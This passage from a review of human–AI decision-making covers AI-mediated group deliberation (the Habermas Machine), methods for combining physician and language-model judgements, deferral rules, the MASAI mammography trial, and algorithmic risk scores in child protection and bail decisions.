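3. A second model, trained on people's earlier reactions to such statements, predicts how each member would rank the drafts.
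4. The system runs a simulated election with the predicted rankings and shows the members the leading drafts.
5. The members rank these drafts themselves, and each writes a criticism of the winner.
6. The system uses the criticisms to write revised drafts and holds another simulated election. The members rank the results, then choose between the first winner and the revised one.

Many of the drafts are nearly identical, so the election needs a voting rule that keeps them from splitting the vote. Suppose three of the five members prefer any version of a compromise to a one-sided statement, but each ranks a different version first. The other two rank the one-sided statement first. If only first choices counted, the one-sided statement would win with two votes, because each version of the compromise would get only one. A rule that compares the drafts in pairs avoids this, since every version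 of the compromise beats the one-sided statement three to two. The Habermas Machine uses a rule of this kind.

Members preferred the revised statement to the first winning statement 64% to 68% of the time. In another experiment, members ranked revisions that used their criticisms above versions that ignored them, so their preference did not come only from having spent more effort.

Groups also became less divided. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the percentage of members on one side of a question minus the percentage on the other, so a four-to-one split scores 60. Agreement rose by about eight points on average, and in one set of groups the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Groups whose members only read one another's opinions showed no such change.

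An analysis of the text found that the statements gave dissenters weight at least in proportion to their numbers, although a system that maximises endorsement might be expected to side with the majority. Dissenters made up 29% of members on average, and their weight was 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones. Opinions still moved towards the majority more often than away from it, with the majority growing in about 30% of discussions and the minority in 20% to 26%.

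Tessler and colleagues repeated the procedure with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, while views on Brexit did not change. They found no evidence that slanted statements from the machine caused the shifts. But a group can still endorse a poorly informed position. The Habermas Machine does not check facts, so if all five members believe something false, the group statement may repeat it.

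### Human and machine facilitators compared

In a separate test, Tessler and colleagues randomly chose one member of each six-person group as mediator. They trained the mediators and offered them a generous bonus for each statement the group preferred to the machine's. The other members preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words to the mediators' 105, but members endorsed them more strongly even after the researchers adjusted for length. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, though not measurably fairer or better at including the minority's view.

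In the rounds where the human mediator's statement won, groups converged about as much as they did with the machine. The benefit may therefore come from the procedure of collecting opinions privately and drafting a single statement to reconcile them, whether a person or a machine writes it.

The human facilitators in Alsobay's study were also ordinary participants. They sent more messages than GPT-4o, but their messages were much shorter, averaging about 9 words compared with 79. GPT-4o addressed a member directly in two-thirds of its messages, compared with a quarter of theirs. Groups rated GPT-4o better at drawing out and summarising information but also more distracting. Some participants said being called on by name reminded them to contribute, while others felt singled out.

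Both experiments show that a language model can match or outperform an untrained person at particular parts of facilitation. Neither included professional facilitators, who might handle a silent member more tactfully or recognise when a quick agreement hides resentment. For groups that would otherwise have no facilitator, it is more relevant to compare the model with no help.

### Objections to the Habermas Machine and later work

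*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out that the Habermas Machine infers people's preferences among the drafts instead of asking for them. It uses these inferred preferences to simulate an election, and members vote only on the drafts that survive it. If the model misreads one person's opinion, members may never see the draft that person would have liked best.

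In a later essay, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that predictions of members' preferences may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English or struggle to express their views, which would give those people less influence. One remedy they propose is to show members the predictions and let them correct mistakes.

Other critics object to the goal of consensus. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that the system is based on a misreading of Habermas, who did not think deliberation should be organised around consensus. Palomo Hernández argues that the choice of training data, target and voting rule builds in a particular view of what deliberation is for. Tessler and colleagues reply that people may endorse a statement as a fair account of their disagreement without sharing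 one opinion. That is a reasonable defence of an individual statement, but the system selects drafts for predicted approval, which still favours avoiding contentious points.

BLOG@CACM's *Computation and Deliberation* argues that AI should support the human and relational side of deliberation. The Habermas Machine removes most of that side by keeping members apart. This reduces social pressure but gives members no chance to build trust, which they may need if they have to carry out the decision together.

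Keeping members apart does make it easier to include more people. In *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, Tessler and colleagues imagine 1,000 residents at 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would write a statement for each table, combine the statements from each cluster of ten tables and then combine the ten results. People could inspect the statements at every stage. But the experiments involved groups of up to five, and Tessler and colleagues warn that a statement for a very large group might be short and bland.

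According to *Habermolt* (2026), human attention is now the limiting factor, since participants still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. The paper proposes delegating deliberation to AI representatives. This would save people time, but they would no longer hear one another's reasons first-hand.

### Influence without a recommendation

A facilitator can influence a decision without recommending anything, by choosing what to include in a summary or whom to ask to speak next. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) looked for such effects in live discussions about dividing real donations among charities. In the larger of their two studies, 675 people worked in groups of three. Each group held three five-minute discussions: one without a facilitator, one with a language model that summarised, and one with a model instructed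 to address common problems such as premature agreement. Before and after each discussion, members privately stated how they would divide the money.

Neither facilitator significantly increased agreement, but participants preferred having one, mainly because they felt it made the discussion more inclusive. However, neither surveys nor transcripts showed more equal participation.

The facilitators also shifted the share of money given to certain charities by up to 5.5 percentage points, or $55 of a $1,000 budget, even though overall agreement did not change. Participants reported more trust in the process in the same conditions where these shifts occurred. The shifts were found in an exploratory analysis of nine charities, so chance may explain some of them. If the effect is real, group members would have trouble detecting it in a single meeting. An employer could test for it by having hiring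 panel members rank the candidates before and after each discussion, then comparing the changes between panels randomly assigned to meet with or without the facilitator.

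## Should judgements be combined by formula, or cases divided between people and machines?

Combining judgements by formula and dividing cases between people and machines can both work better than showing people a machine's advice and letting them decide. A formula suits decisions that people and a machine can each make separately, especially when there are past outcomes for deciding how much weight to give each. Dividing cases suits large, steady streams of similar decisions. It also has the strongest evidence from real use, a Swedish trial in which an AI system chose which mammograms needed a second reader. The evidence for formulas comes mostly from researchers recombining answers people had already given, so it doesn't cover how people would behave under such a system.

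### Why giving advice first wastes much of it

The usual arrangement, in which a machine advises and a person decides, works only if the person can tell good advice from bad. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) measured how well people do this in ten earlier datasets, on topics including skin cancer, colonoscopy, deepfake videos, fake reviews and rearrest. When the machine contradicted a person's first answer, the person switched to the machine's answer 34% of the time if it was right and 20% of the time if it was wrong. People had some sense of which advice was good, but they rejected about two-thirds of the machine's corrections.

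Training a machine to be strong where people are weak may not solve this. In *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026) argue that people lose trust in a machine that contradicts them when they feel sure, and then ignore it when they need it. In their model, people keep their own answer whenever they are confident. When they are unsure, they follow the machine with a probability equal to the share of confident cases in which it agrees with them.

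Suppose a panel member is right about 60% of the applicants she is unsure of, and the algorithm is right about 80% of them. If the algorithm agrees with her on 90% of the applicants she is confident about, she follows its advice on 90% of the unsure ones and judges 78% of all the unsure ones correctly. If it agrees with her on only 60% of the confident ones, she follows its advice on 60% of the unsure ones and judges 72% correctly, even though its advice on them is equally accurate in both cases.

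Amin and colleagues propose using two models. One is trained to agree with people and advises on cases where the person is probably confident. The other is trained to be accurate and advises on the remaining cases. In tests with simulated human responses, this raised team accuracy by up to 9% over a standard model. However, if a panel member is confident and wrong, the first model will tend to confirm the mistake, and she will take its agreement as a second opinion. The alternatives below avoid this problem by not asking anyone to judge the advice.

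### Adding up ranked answers

A formula can combine separate answers even when there are thousands of possible answers. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, did this with 2,133 written medical cases from an online platform where doctors practise diagnosis. Physicians had given 40,762 responses, each a single diagnosis or a ranked list. Five language models, including OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, each listed their five most probable diagnoses for the same cases.

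The first job was to recognise when two people meant the same disease. Software matched every answer to an entry in SNOMED CT, a standard medical vocabulary, so that "HIV disease" and "HIV infection" counted as one diagnosis. Each diagnosis then received a score:

score = sum over all contributors of (contributor's weight ÷ rank the contributor gave it)

Suppose each physician has a weight of 1 and a language model has a weight of 1.5. One physician ranks pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung) first and pneumonia second. The model ranks pneumonia first, heart failure second and pulmonary embolism third.

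| Diagnosis | Physician | Language model | Total | Total if a second physician lists only embolism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.50 | 1.50 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Pulmonary embolism | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 2.50 |
| Heart failure | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

With one physician, the formula puts pneumonia first. A second physician who independently suspects an embolism reverses the order.

Zöller and colleagues set the weights using a fifth of the cases and tested the formula on the rest. Every contributor started with a weight of 1 and gained more for each correct answer that others had missed. In a group of three, a contributor gained two-thirds for being the only one right, a third for being one of two, and nothing when all three were right. The physicians shared a single weight because many had answered too few cases for individual weights.

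Mixed groups were more accurate than groups of only physicians or only language models. Adding the best or second-best model to a group of physicians helped more than adding another physician. Adding one physician also improved every model, although four of the five models were more accurate than the average physician.

These gains came from physicians and models making different errors. Depending on the model, the machine's list omitted the correct diagnosis in 34% to 54% of cases. A single physician named it in 30% to 38% of those cases, and a group of five physicians in 55% to 65%. The models were more likely to agree with one another than with physicians, particularly when they were wrong, so a second model was a weaker check than a physician. Most combinations did better with learned weights, but mixed groups generally outperformed individual physicians and models even with equal weights.

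The physicians in these groups answered alone and never discussed a case, so the results show what their separate opinions contain. Physicians in a real meeting might use those opinions better or worse. Editors had also chosen the cases partly for their teaching value, which probably left out many of the easy cases that make up much of a doctor's day. Zöller and colleagues therefore regard the gains as an upper limit for clinical practice. Current language models are also much stronger than these five and probably leave fewer errors for physicians to correct.

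### Weighting answers by confidence

The ranking formula gives a doctor's first choice the same score whether it is a guess or a near-certainty. Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, use confidence directly. For a choice between options A and B, they estimate the probability that A is right as

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(β₀ + β_H·x_H + β_M·x_M))

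Here x_H is the human's confidence, positive if the human chose A and negative if the human chose B, and x_M is the machine's confidence, signed the same way. The weights β_H and β_M come from past cases with known answers. They are larger for a judge who is more accurate and whose confidence is a better guide to accuracy. The constant β₀ corrects for any overall bias towards one option. Each further person or machine adds a term.

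Suppose β₀ is 0, β_H is 1 and β_M is 2. A person chooses A with a confidence of 0.9, and the machine chooses B with a confidence of 0.3. The sum is 0.9 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.3, which gives A a 57% chance, so the person's higher confidence outweighs the machine's larger weight. If the machine's confidence were 0.6, the sum would be −0.3 and the formula would favour B.

Yáñez and colleagues tested the formula on the task of choosing which of two versions of a neuroscience abstract reported the real results. The 171 experts made 503 judgements and were right 63% of the time when their confidence was low and 82% when it was high. Adding one expert to any combination of three language models from Meta's Llama 2 family improved accuracy, even though the models were more accurate than the experts.

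When the researchers replaced every confidence rating with the same number, adding a person no longer helped reliably. Confidence mattered less on the distorted photographs that Steyvers and colleagues had used. People improved the machine teams with or without confidence ratings, and machine-only teams did better without the ratings. An employer would therefore need to check whether its panel's confidence predicts accuracy before building it into a formula.

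The researchers avoided the strongest language models and the hardest version of the task because a person may have nothing to add to a much better machine. Their result shows that a weaker judge can improve a stronger one's judgements, but only when the gap in ability between them is moderate.

Weights can also be set by judgement. *Deep learning-based automated detection of fetal corpus callosum abnormalities in prenatal ultrasound* combined machine and doctor scores to detect a missing structure in the fetal brain. The machine's score counted for 70% of the total when the doctor was junior and 50% when the doctor was senior. Senior doctors improved from 96.8% to 98.1%, while the machine alone averaged 97%, so the combination beat both by only about one case in 100.

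The greatest weakness of any such formula for a group is that it combines conclusions without the facts behind them. In the hiring panel's hidden profile, combining the members' private answers gives candidate B instead of the better-supported A, however the employer sets the weights. The formula can produce A only if the algorithm has the missing facts and enough weight to outweigh all three members. Otherwise, the members have to share what they know in discussion.

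### Asking a second person only after a disagreement

Berger and colleagues tested a simpler rule that needs no weights. They call it a hybrid confirmation tree:

1. A person and a machine judge the case without seeing each other's answers.
2. If they agree, their answer stands.
3. If they disagree, a second person judges the case, and that person's answer is final.

For a yes-or-no question, the result is always the same as a majority vote among the two people and the machine, but the second person is needed only when their vote could change the outcome.

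If all three make independent errors, with both people right with probability h and the machine with probability a, the accuracy of the rule is

h·a + h²(1 − a) + h(1 − h)a

The first term covers cases where the first person and the machine are both right. The other two cover disagreements that the second person settles correctly. With people who are right 70% of the time and a machine that is right 80% of the time, the rule is right 82.6% of the time, and the second person judges 38 cases in 100. The rule is more accurate than the machine alone as long as a is below h² / (h² + (1 − h)²). For these people, that limit is about 84%, and a more accurate machine would do better alone.

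Berger and colleagues tested the rule on more than 41,000 existing decisions by 1,229 people, trying every possible pair of people on each case. The rule was more accurate than a person with machine advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, with a pooled gain of 4.45 points. When the machine explained its advice, the rule did better in 11 of 16 comparisons and worse in three, all involving fake hotel reviews. People alone detected these only 51% of the time, so a second person's judgement was close to chance.

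The rule does not make people better at rejecting bad advice. About 34 of every 100 cases began with a disagreement. The averages across the datasets imply the following results per 100 cases.

| Who settles the disagreement | Settled correctly when the machine was right (21 cases) | Settled correctly when the machine was wrong (13 cases) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first person, after seeing the advice | 7.1 | 10.4 | 17.5 |
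| A second person, without seeing the advice | 14.9 | 6.1 | 21.0 |
| Nobody: the machine's answer stands | 21.0 | 0 | 21.0 |

The second person rejected the machine's wrong answers much less often than the advised person did, because people tend to find the same cases hard. The rule still gained overall because the machine was right in most disagreements. On average, the rule was only about as accurate as following the machine every time, though it beat the machine on some datasets. Its average advantage over advice is therefore augmentation, with no clear sign of complementarity.

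The comparison also favours the rule because the rule uses a second person on 22% to 49% of cases, while the advised person works alone, so some of the gain may come from the extra person. A fairer test would let advised people consult a colleague equally often.

The people in these datasets also didn't know they were breaking a tie. A real second reader would know that a colleague and a machine had disagreed, and might guess which judgement came from which. Berger and colleagues suggest giving tie-breaking to senior staff, whose time is scarce. Their estimates support this, since people gained 5.6 to 17 points compared with receiving advice when a high performer broke the ties, and lost 1 to 3.3 points when a low performer did.

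### Letting the machine decide some cases

All the arrangements so far require a person to judge every case. Under deferral, the machine decides some cases alone and passes the rest to people. The simplest version passes on every case where the machine is unsure, but this ignores whether people would do any better. David Madras, Toniann Pitassi and Richard Zemel proposed in 2018 that a model should learn when to defer by taking account of how accurate and how biased the people receiving its cases are. In 2020, Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag trained a single model that treats "pass this to the expert" as one more possible answer. In outline, the procedure is:

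1. Collect past cases with the machine's answer, the person's answer and the true outcome.
2. Use them to estimate how likely the machine and the person each are to be right about a new case, given its features.
3. Pass the case on if the person's advantage is worth the cost of their time. Otherwise let the machine's answer stand.

Suppose an employer has 100 applications of three kinds.

| Kind of application | Number | Machine gets right | Person gets right | Who should decide |
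|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional career | 60 | 57 | 51 | Machine |
| Recent change of career | 20 | 12 | 16 | Person |
| Very little information | 20 | 13 | 11 | Machine |
| Total | 100 | 82 | 78 | 86 when divided this way |

The division beats both the machine alone and the person alone, and the person reads only 20 applications. If the machine passed the person every case it found difficult, the person would also receive the 20 applications with very little information, the total would fall to 84, and the person's workload would double. In the 2024 meta-analysis, the image-classification experiment that divided the work and beat both people and machine used a rule of this kind.

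Deferral requires true outcomes against which to check both judges, but the employer never learns how rejected applicants would have performed. It also requires the cases to stay much the same. If a new type of job cut the machine's accuracy on conventional careers from 95% to 75%, the divided system would get 74 right, fewer than the person alone. Nobody would be reading those applications, so the drop would probably go unnoticed. Sending people a random sample of the machine's cases would reveal the problem, but it would use up some of the time saved.

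For a panel, step 2 should use the accuracy of the group's verdict, which may differ greatly from that of its average member. Under deferral, members who see only difficult cases may tire or lose their sense of what an ordinary application looks like, and records from before deferral began would not show this.

### Sorting mammograms for one reader or two

Breast cancer screening allows a more cautious division. European programmes normally have two radiologists read each mammogram, although the great majority of women screened do not have cancer. In the Swedish MASAI trial, an AI system chose which scans a second radiologist should read, but a radiologist still read every scan.

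In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues used an AI system that gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. Second readings were most likely to matter for scans scoring 10, because in earlier studies those scans contained 87% to 90% of the cancers detected by screening.

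The AI system also advised the radiologists, who could see its risk score from the start. For scans scoring 8 or more, they first read the images unmarked and then switched on marks showing suspicious areas. Difficult scans went to a meeting where two radiologists decided together. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every scan without AI. In both groups, the second reader could see the first reader's verdict, so their judgements were not independent.

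The trial randomised 105,934 women. Radiologists rolled a die before each session to decide which group's scans to read. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found and the workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) added the main result, the number of interval cancers. These are cancers diagnosed after a clear scan and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last screening.

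| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of all these cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women called back who did not have cancer | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

AI-supported reading found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings, without a significant increase in false alarms. The trial was designed to show that it would lead to at most 20% more interval cancers than standard reading. It narrowly succeeded, with a plausible range from 35% fewer to 18% more. The Straits Times' *AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds* highlights a 12% drop, which could be due to chance because that range includes both decreases and increases.

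The rates imply that radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but only about 11 fewer appeared afterwards. Many of the extra cancers might have surfaced at the next screening, in which case finding them early may help. Others might never have caused harm, and finding those would lead to unnecessary treatment. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the least aggressive type of very early cancer in the AI group, which is a reassuring sign. The next round of screening should give a clearer answer.

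Sorting alone is unlikely to explain the extra cancers found, because removing the second reader from 93% of scans gives radiologists fewer chances to spot a cancer. The risk scores and marks probably led to most of the extra detections, while the sorting saved time. But the trial tested them all together. A third group with sorting but no marks would have helped separate their effects.

Radiologists used their own judgement as well as the system's. They were told to call back women in the highest-risk 1% unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, yet they called back only 39% of them. They may also have improved with practice. The increase in cancers found was 20% among the first 80,000 women and 29% in the whole trial, though this change is small enough to be chance. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists learned from the follow-up tests on women they had called back, a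 kind of feedback that most laboratory experiments lack.

MASAI demonstrates augmentation but cannot test complementarity, because no group of scans went to the machine alone. Another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, comes closer to testing it. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the trial's radiologists read the scans without seeing the AI system's results, and a scan that scored above a set level went to a consensus discussion even if no radiologist had flagged it. This resembles the disagreement rule, except that a small group replaces the second person. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that, compared with two radiologists, one radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers and AI as the only first reader found 2% fewer. Both differences were small enough to be due to chance. The AI-only figure also depended on people,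 since radiologists discussed the flagged scans.

MASAI used one type of mammography machine and one AI system, and most of its readers were experienced, so screening programmes elsewhere may get different results. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) describes a much larger trial that began in November 2026 and will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years.

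### Dividing the parts of a decision

People and machines can also take different parts of the same case. The idea goes back at least to 1951, when the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on air traffic control that listed what each did better. In that list, people were better at noticing faint signals, recognising patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts and exercising judgement, while machines were better at responding quickly, repeating routine tasks, calculating and doing several things at once.

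The list depends on the strengths of people and machines staying fixed, but they have changed. Pattern recognition was listed as a human strength in 1951, but in MASAI it was what the AI system contributed. In 2026, Gonzalez and colleagues published a framework in *PNAS Nexus* that addresses how people and AI systems can complement each other in making decisions. Such a framework can suggest how to divide a task, but experiments are needed to show whether that division works better than the alternatives.

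Few experiments have divided work between people and machines, although divided work did better on average in the 2026 meta-analysis. Of the cases described earlier, Wittman's scale, which combined clinicians' judgements, was a success, as were the therapists who corrected a machine's analysis. People did worse when they edited machine-written summaries than when they wrote their own.

These mixed results suggest asking whether people or machines are better at each step of the actual task, and by how much. A general list of human and machine strengths would not have predicted that editing a draft would hurt. For the hiring panel, one plausible division would have members rate each interview answer separately while software combines the ratings. The employer could test this division against the panel's usual verdicts.

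### What each arrangement needs

The choice depends largely on what an organisation knows about its cases and its judges.

| Arrangement | Independent first judgements | Known confidence | Past outcomes | Stable cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice, then a human verdict | Not required | Helps if accurate | Needed to learn when to trust the machine | Less critical if people notice changes |
| Adding up ranked answers | Required | Only a ranking | Needed for learned weights, not for equal ones | Needed for learned weights |
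| Weighting by confidence | Required | Required from everyone | Required | Required |
| Second person after a disagreement | Required | Not required | Not required to run it | Less critical, but the machine must stay accurate |
| Deferral | Not required | Estimated for each case | Required for people and machine | Critical, since nobody sees some cases |
| Sorting for one reader or two | Not required | Machine's risk score | Required to set the cut-off | Important, but a person sees every case |
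| Dividing parts of a decision | Not required | Not required | Needed to find who does each part better | Important if abilities or tasks change |

An organisation with data on few outcomes can still check whether its machine is roughly as accurate as its people, and the disagreement rule requires little more than that. A screening programme learns within a couple of years which scans it misjudged, so it can justify a more ambitious division of cases between people and machines.

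The hiring panel has too little data on outcomes to learn weights from, which also makes deferral risky. Instead, one member and the algorithm could separately sort the applications into "interview" and "reject", and the full panel could discuss only those on which they disagree. The panel would then have time to share what each member knows about perhaps a third of the applications, instead of skimming all of them. No experiment has tried this with a real panel. It could also fail without anyone noticing if the algorithm had learned from the same panel's past ratings, because the algorithm and the member would then share mistakes, and the applications they both misjudged would never reach the full panel.

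## When does human oversight improve decisions in public services, courts and hospitals?

Human oversight improves decisions when people know something relevant that the machine does not, and have the time and motive to use that knowledge. Giving people the power to overrule the machine is not enough by itself. In a randomised trial in Colorado, child protection teams that could consult a risk score appear to have protected children better than teams that could not. A risk score did not help a judge in Wisconsin make better bail decisions. Elsewhere in the United States, most judges in one city did worse than an algorithm when they overruled it.

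### A risk score for child protection teams

Laboratory studies mostly used groups of strangers with little at stake. Grimon and Mills (2026), in *Better Together?*, studied teams in a large Colorado county whose ordinary work was deciding which reports of suspected child abuse or neglect to investigate. Three or four teams met each weekday morning, each with about five social workers, including a supervisor, drawn from a pool of about 170. The agency could not visit every family, and the teams chose to investigate about 30% of reports.

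The algorithm estimated the chance that a child would enter foster care within two years and converted it to a score from 1 to 20. A score of 1 meant a chance below 0.5%, a score of 15 meant 14%, and a score of 20 meant 48%. The estimate relied mainly on the household's past contact with child protection. It did not use the new report, because the agency did not upload call text to the state's servers. Workers could look up nearly everything the algorithm used, so the score mostly saved them the work of piecing together a family's history.

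Each case followed the same steps:

1. The team hears the full report read aloud.
2. One worker, usually the supervisor, looks up each child's score. For families in the comparison group, the screen shows no score.
3. The team discusses the allegation and the family's history while a member takes notes.
4. The team agrees unanimously on what to do.

Workers could ignore the score without penalty. They recorded it in their notes for at least 73% of the children who had one. Their training included examples of why the score could not settle a case. State law requires an investigation when a report clearly alleges sexual abuse, even if the child has no history and therefore a low score. A child with a long history may score high, but the agency should not investigate if the new report doesn't describe abuse or neglect.

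The trial randomised households and covered 4,681 children named in 2,832 reports between November 2020 and March 2022. Grimon and Mills used statewide hospital records to measure harm, starting 30 days after each report. They looked for six kinds of visit that earlier research had linked to maltreatment.

| Hospital visits per child | Without the score | Change with the score | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
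| Emergency, urgent or trauma admissions | 0.543 | −13% | 0.112 |
| Admissions with an injury | 0.166 | −21% | 0.068 |
| Avoidable emergency visits | 0.137 | −12% | 0.335 |
| Visits related to drugs or alcohol | 0.079 | −44% | 0.063 |
| Assault or self-harm | 0.015 | −34% | 0.142 |
| Maltreatment confirmed by a doctor | 0.012 | −16% | 0.585 |

All six measures fell, but none of the falls is statistically significant at the 5% level. For injuries, the data are consistent with anything from about 42% fewer admissions to 2% more. An index averaging the six measures fell by 0.05 standard deviations, which is just significant (p = 0.046). Grimon and Mills had chosen the six measures in advance but not the method of averaging them, and the other methods they tried gave p-values from 0.045 to 0.10.

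The randomisation was also flawed. A programming error overwrote the assignments of 238 children, whom the researchers dropped, and another 80 moved from the comparison group to the group with scores. Under the least favourable assumption about those 80, the p-value for the index rises to 0.10. The trial is therefore reasonable but not strong evidence of augmentation. An evaluation of a similar tool at another agency can't confirm the result, because COVID disruption and a different design left that study too weak to detect effects on children.

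### What the score changed

Teams with the score seem to have chosen different children to investigate at every level of the score, though they did not investigate more families or more of the high-scoring ones. Later harm among the children they decided not to investigate was 0.06 standard deviations lower than when teams did not have the score (p = 0.07), which suggests that they overlooked fewer children in danger. Investigators found injuries in about 11% of the cases that teams with the score chose to investigate, compared with 6% for teams without it.

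A score could improve decisions even when people don't follow it. It measures risk from history, while the team has to judge what a visit now would add. Suppose one child scores 18 because of many earlier reports, but the new call repeats an old complaint and an investigator visited the family two months ago. The child's risk is high, but another visit may achieve little. A second child scores 6, but a teacher has reported fresh bruises since a parent's new partner moved in, so a visit could achieve a great deal. In the trial, 30% of the children with the highest score had already been investigated in the previous year.

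Grimon and Mills think the score summarised long, disorganised records, which freed the teams to concentrate on the new allegation and on what had changed in the family. The teams' notes give this some support. When teams had the score, the share of notes mentioning siblings or custody rose from 59% to 63%, and the share with words about time, such as "new", "prior" or "immediate", rose from 65% to 69%. The reduction in harm came almost entirely from complicated cases, where the notes expressed uncertainty, the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes, or the child had recently been in hospital.

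These changes are small and the notes vary in quality, so the explanation is plausible but not established. Grimon and Mills also can't rule out that any reminder to consider family history would have worked as well as the score. If so, the tool helped by supporting the team's process rather than by giving advice, and a checklist might replace it. A trial could test this by prompting some teams to review the history without showing them a score.

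The score may also have reduced unequal treatment. Without it, Black children with below-average scores were about 43 percentage points more likely to be investigated than other children in that group. The gap almost disappeared when the score was used. But the trial included only 170 Black children, and the size of the change depends on how the researchers treat children whose race was not recorded.

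Every worker in the trial decided as part of a team, so the trial can't show whether teams used the score better than individuals would have. Most teams had four to six members. The reduction in harm looked somewhat greater in larger teams, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Some disparities between groups of children shrank more when larger teams had the score, but the agency did not assign team sizes at random, so other differences between the teams or their cases could explain this. The teams avoided the pattern in the COMPAS experiment, where groups followed the machine more often than individuals did, whether or not the machine was right.

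### Would the algorithm have done better alone?

To show complementarity, the teams with the score must also beat the algorithm alone. The trial had no algorithm-only group because state law did not allow decisions to be made by score alone. Grimon and Mills instead estimated what would have happened if the agency had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores.

They used the comparison group, where teams had decided without the score. Those teams investigated high- and low-scoring children at about the same rate, so their choices would have overlapped with the algorithm's little more than by chance. This implies roughly the following numbers for every 100 children.

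| | Algorithm would investigate | Algorithm would not investigate |
|---|---|---|
| **Team investigated** | 9: actual outcome known | 21: assumed no worse off without the visit |
| **Team did not investigate** | 21: actual outcome, minus an assumed benefit from a visit | 49: actual outcome known |

The estimate therefore relies on assumptions for about 42 of every 100 children. The assumption in the top right cell favours the algorithm, because those children keep any benefit of a visit the algorithm would not have ordered. For the bottom left cell, Grimon and Mills tried a range of values for how much a visit reduces harm, since nobody knows the true value.

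Teams with the score did slightly better than this favourable version of the algorithm, as long as a visit reduced harm by less than one standard deviation. That limit is generous, since children who entered foster care differed from the rest by only about half a standard deviation. The paper concludes that people and the algorithm together outperformed either alone, but the teams' advantage over the algorithm was not statistically significant, so the estimate does not support such a firm conclusion.

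The calculation also assumes that a visit helps every child equally and never does harm. The algorithm is a weak comparison too, because it predicted foster care from past records and was not designed to choose whom to visit. A machine that also read the new allegation, as current language models could, might choose much better.

A second check, which needs fewer assumptions, covers the children with a score of 20 whom the teams chose not to investigate. A rule requiring an investigation at that score would have reached these children. Their later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when teams worked without the score, but only 0.1 above when teams had it (p = 0.07 for the difference). Teams with the score had apparently found most of the high-scoring children in danger without being required to follow it, so a compulsory rule would have added little.

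### What happens when judges overrule an algorithm

Bail decisions are harder to evaluate because a court sees only some of the relevant outcomes. The court learns whether a person it releases commits a new crime, but when a judge demands cash bail, nobody learns what the person would have done if released without it. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) used a randomised study in Dane County, Wisconsin, to estimate how an algorithm's advice changed a judge's use of unnecessary cash bail. Arrestees were randomly assigned to have their cases decided with or without the advice, which made the two groups alike. Suppose 75% of each group would commit no crime if released without bail. If 60% of the group without the advice are released and commit no crime, the other 15% must have received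 cash bail unnecessarily. If the figure with the advice is 62%, that leaves 13%, so the advice has reduced unnecessary bail by two percentage points. The reduction would still be two points if the true total were 80%, so the researchers don't need to know the total.

The advice came from the Public Safety Assessment, which uses nine facts about the arrestee's age and criminal history to score the risk of a missed court date, a new crime and a new violent crime. A fixed formula then recommends either cash bail or release on a signed promise to return. The same judge handled cases with and without the recommendation.

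Across 1,891 cases, the judge disagreed with the algorithm's recommendation about 25% of the time when it was visible and 30% when it was not, so seeing it had some influence. But the judge's decisions did not measurably improve. Following the algorithm would not have improved them either, because it would have led to substantially more unnecessary bail without a clear reduction in new crimes by people released. The algorithm recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, while the judge imposed it in about 25%, according to counts in an earlier version of the paper by Ben-Michael and colleagues (2024).

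Whether the judge was better than the algorithm therefore depends partly on values. Ben-Michael and colleagues found a clear advantage for the judge if one unnecessary demand for bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as one release followed by a new crime. At all lower ratios, neither was clearly better. They also found that the best rule for when to show the judge the recommendation was to show it only for people with several high risk scores, but this would have cut the error rate by just one percentage point. All these figures are interim results from one judge and about 40% of the trial's cases.

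Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied cases in which judges in one American city overrode an algorithm's bail recommendation. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm in these cases, and that most judges chose which recommendations to override no better than at random. The other 10% were both more accurate and fairer than the algorithm.

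This does not necessarily conflict with the Wisconsin result. The judge there may belong to the skilled minority, or the algorithm may have been weaker. The studies also used different standards. Angelova and colleagues looked at misconduct among the people released, while the Wisconsin algorithm's main fault was unnecessary bail.

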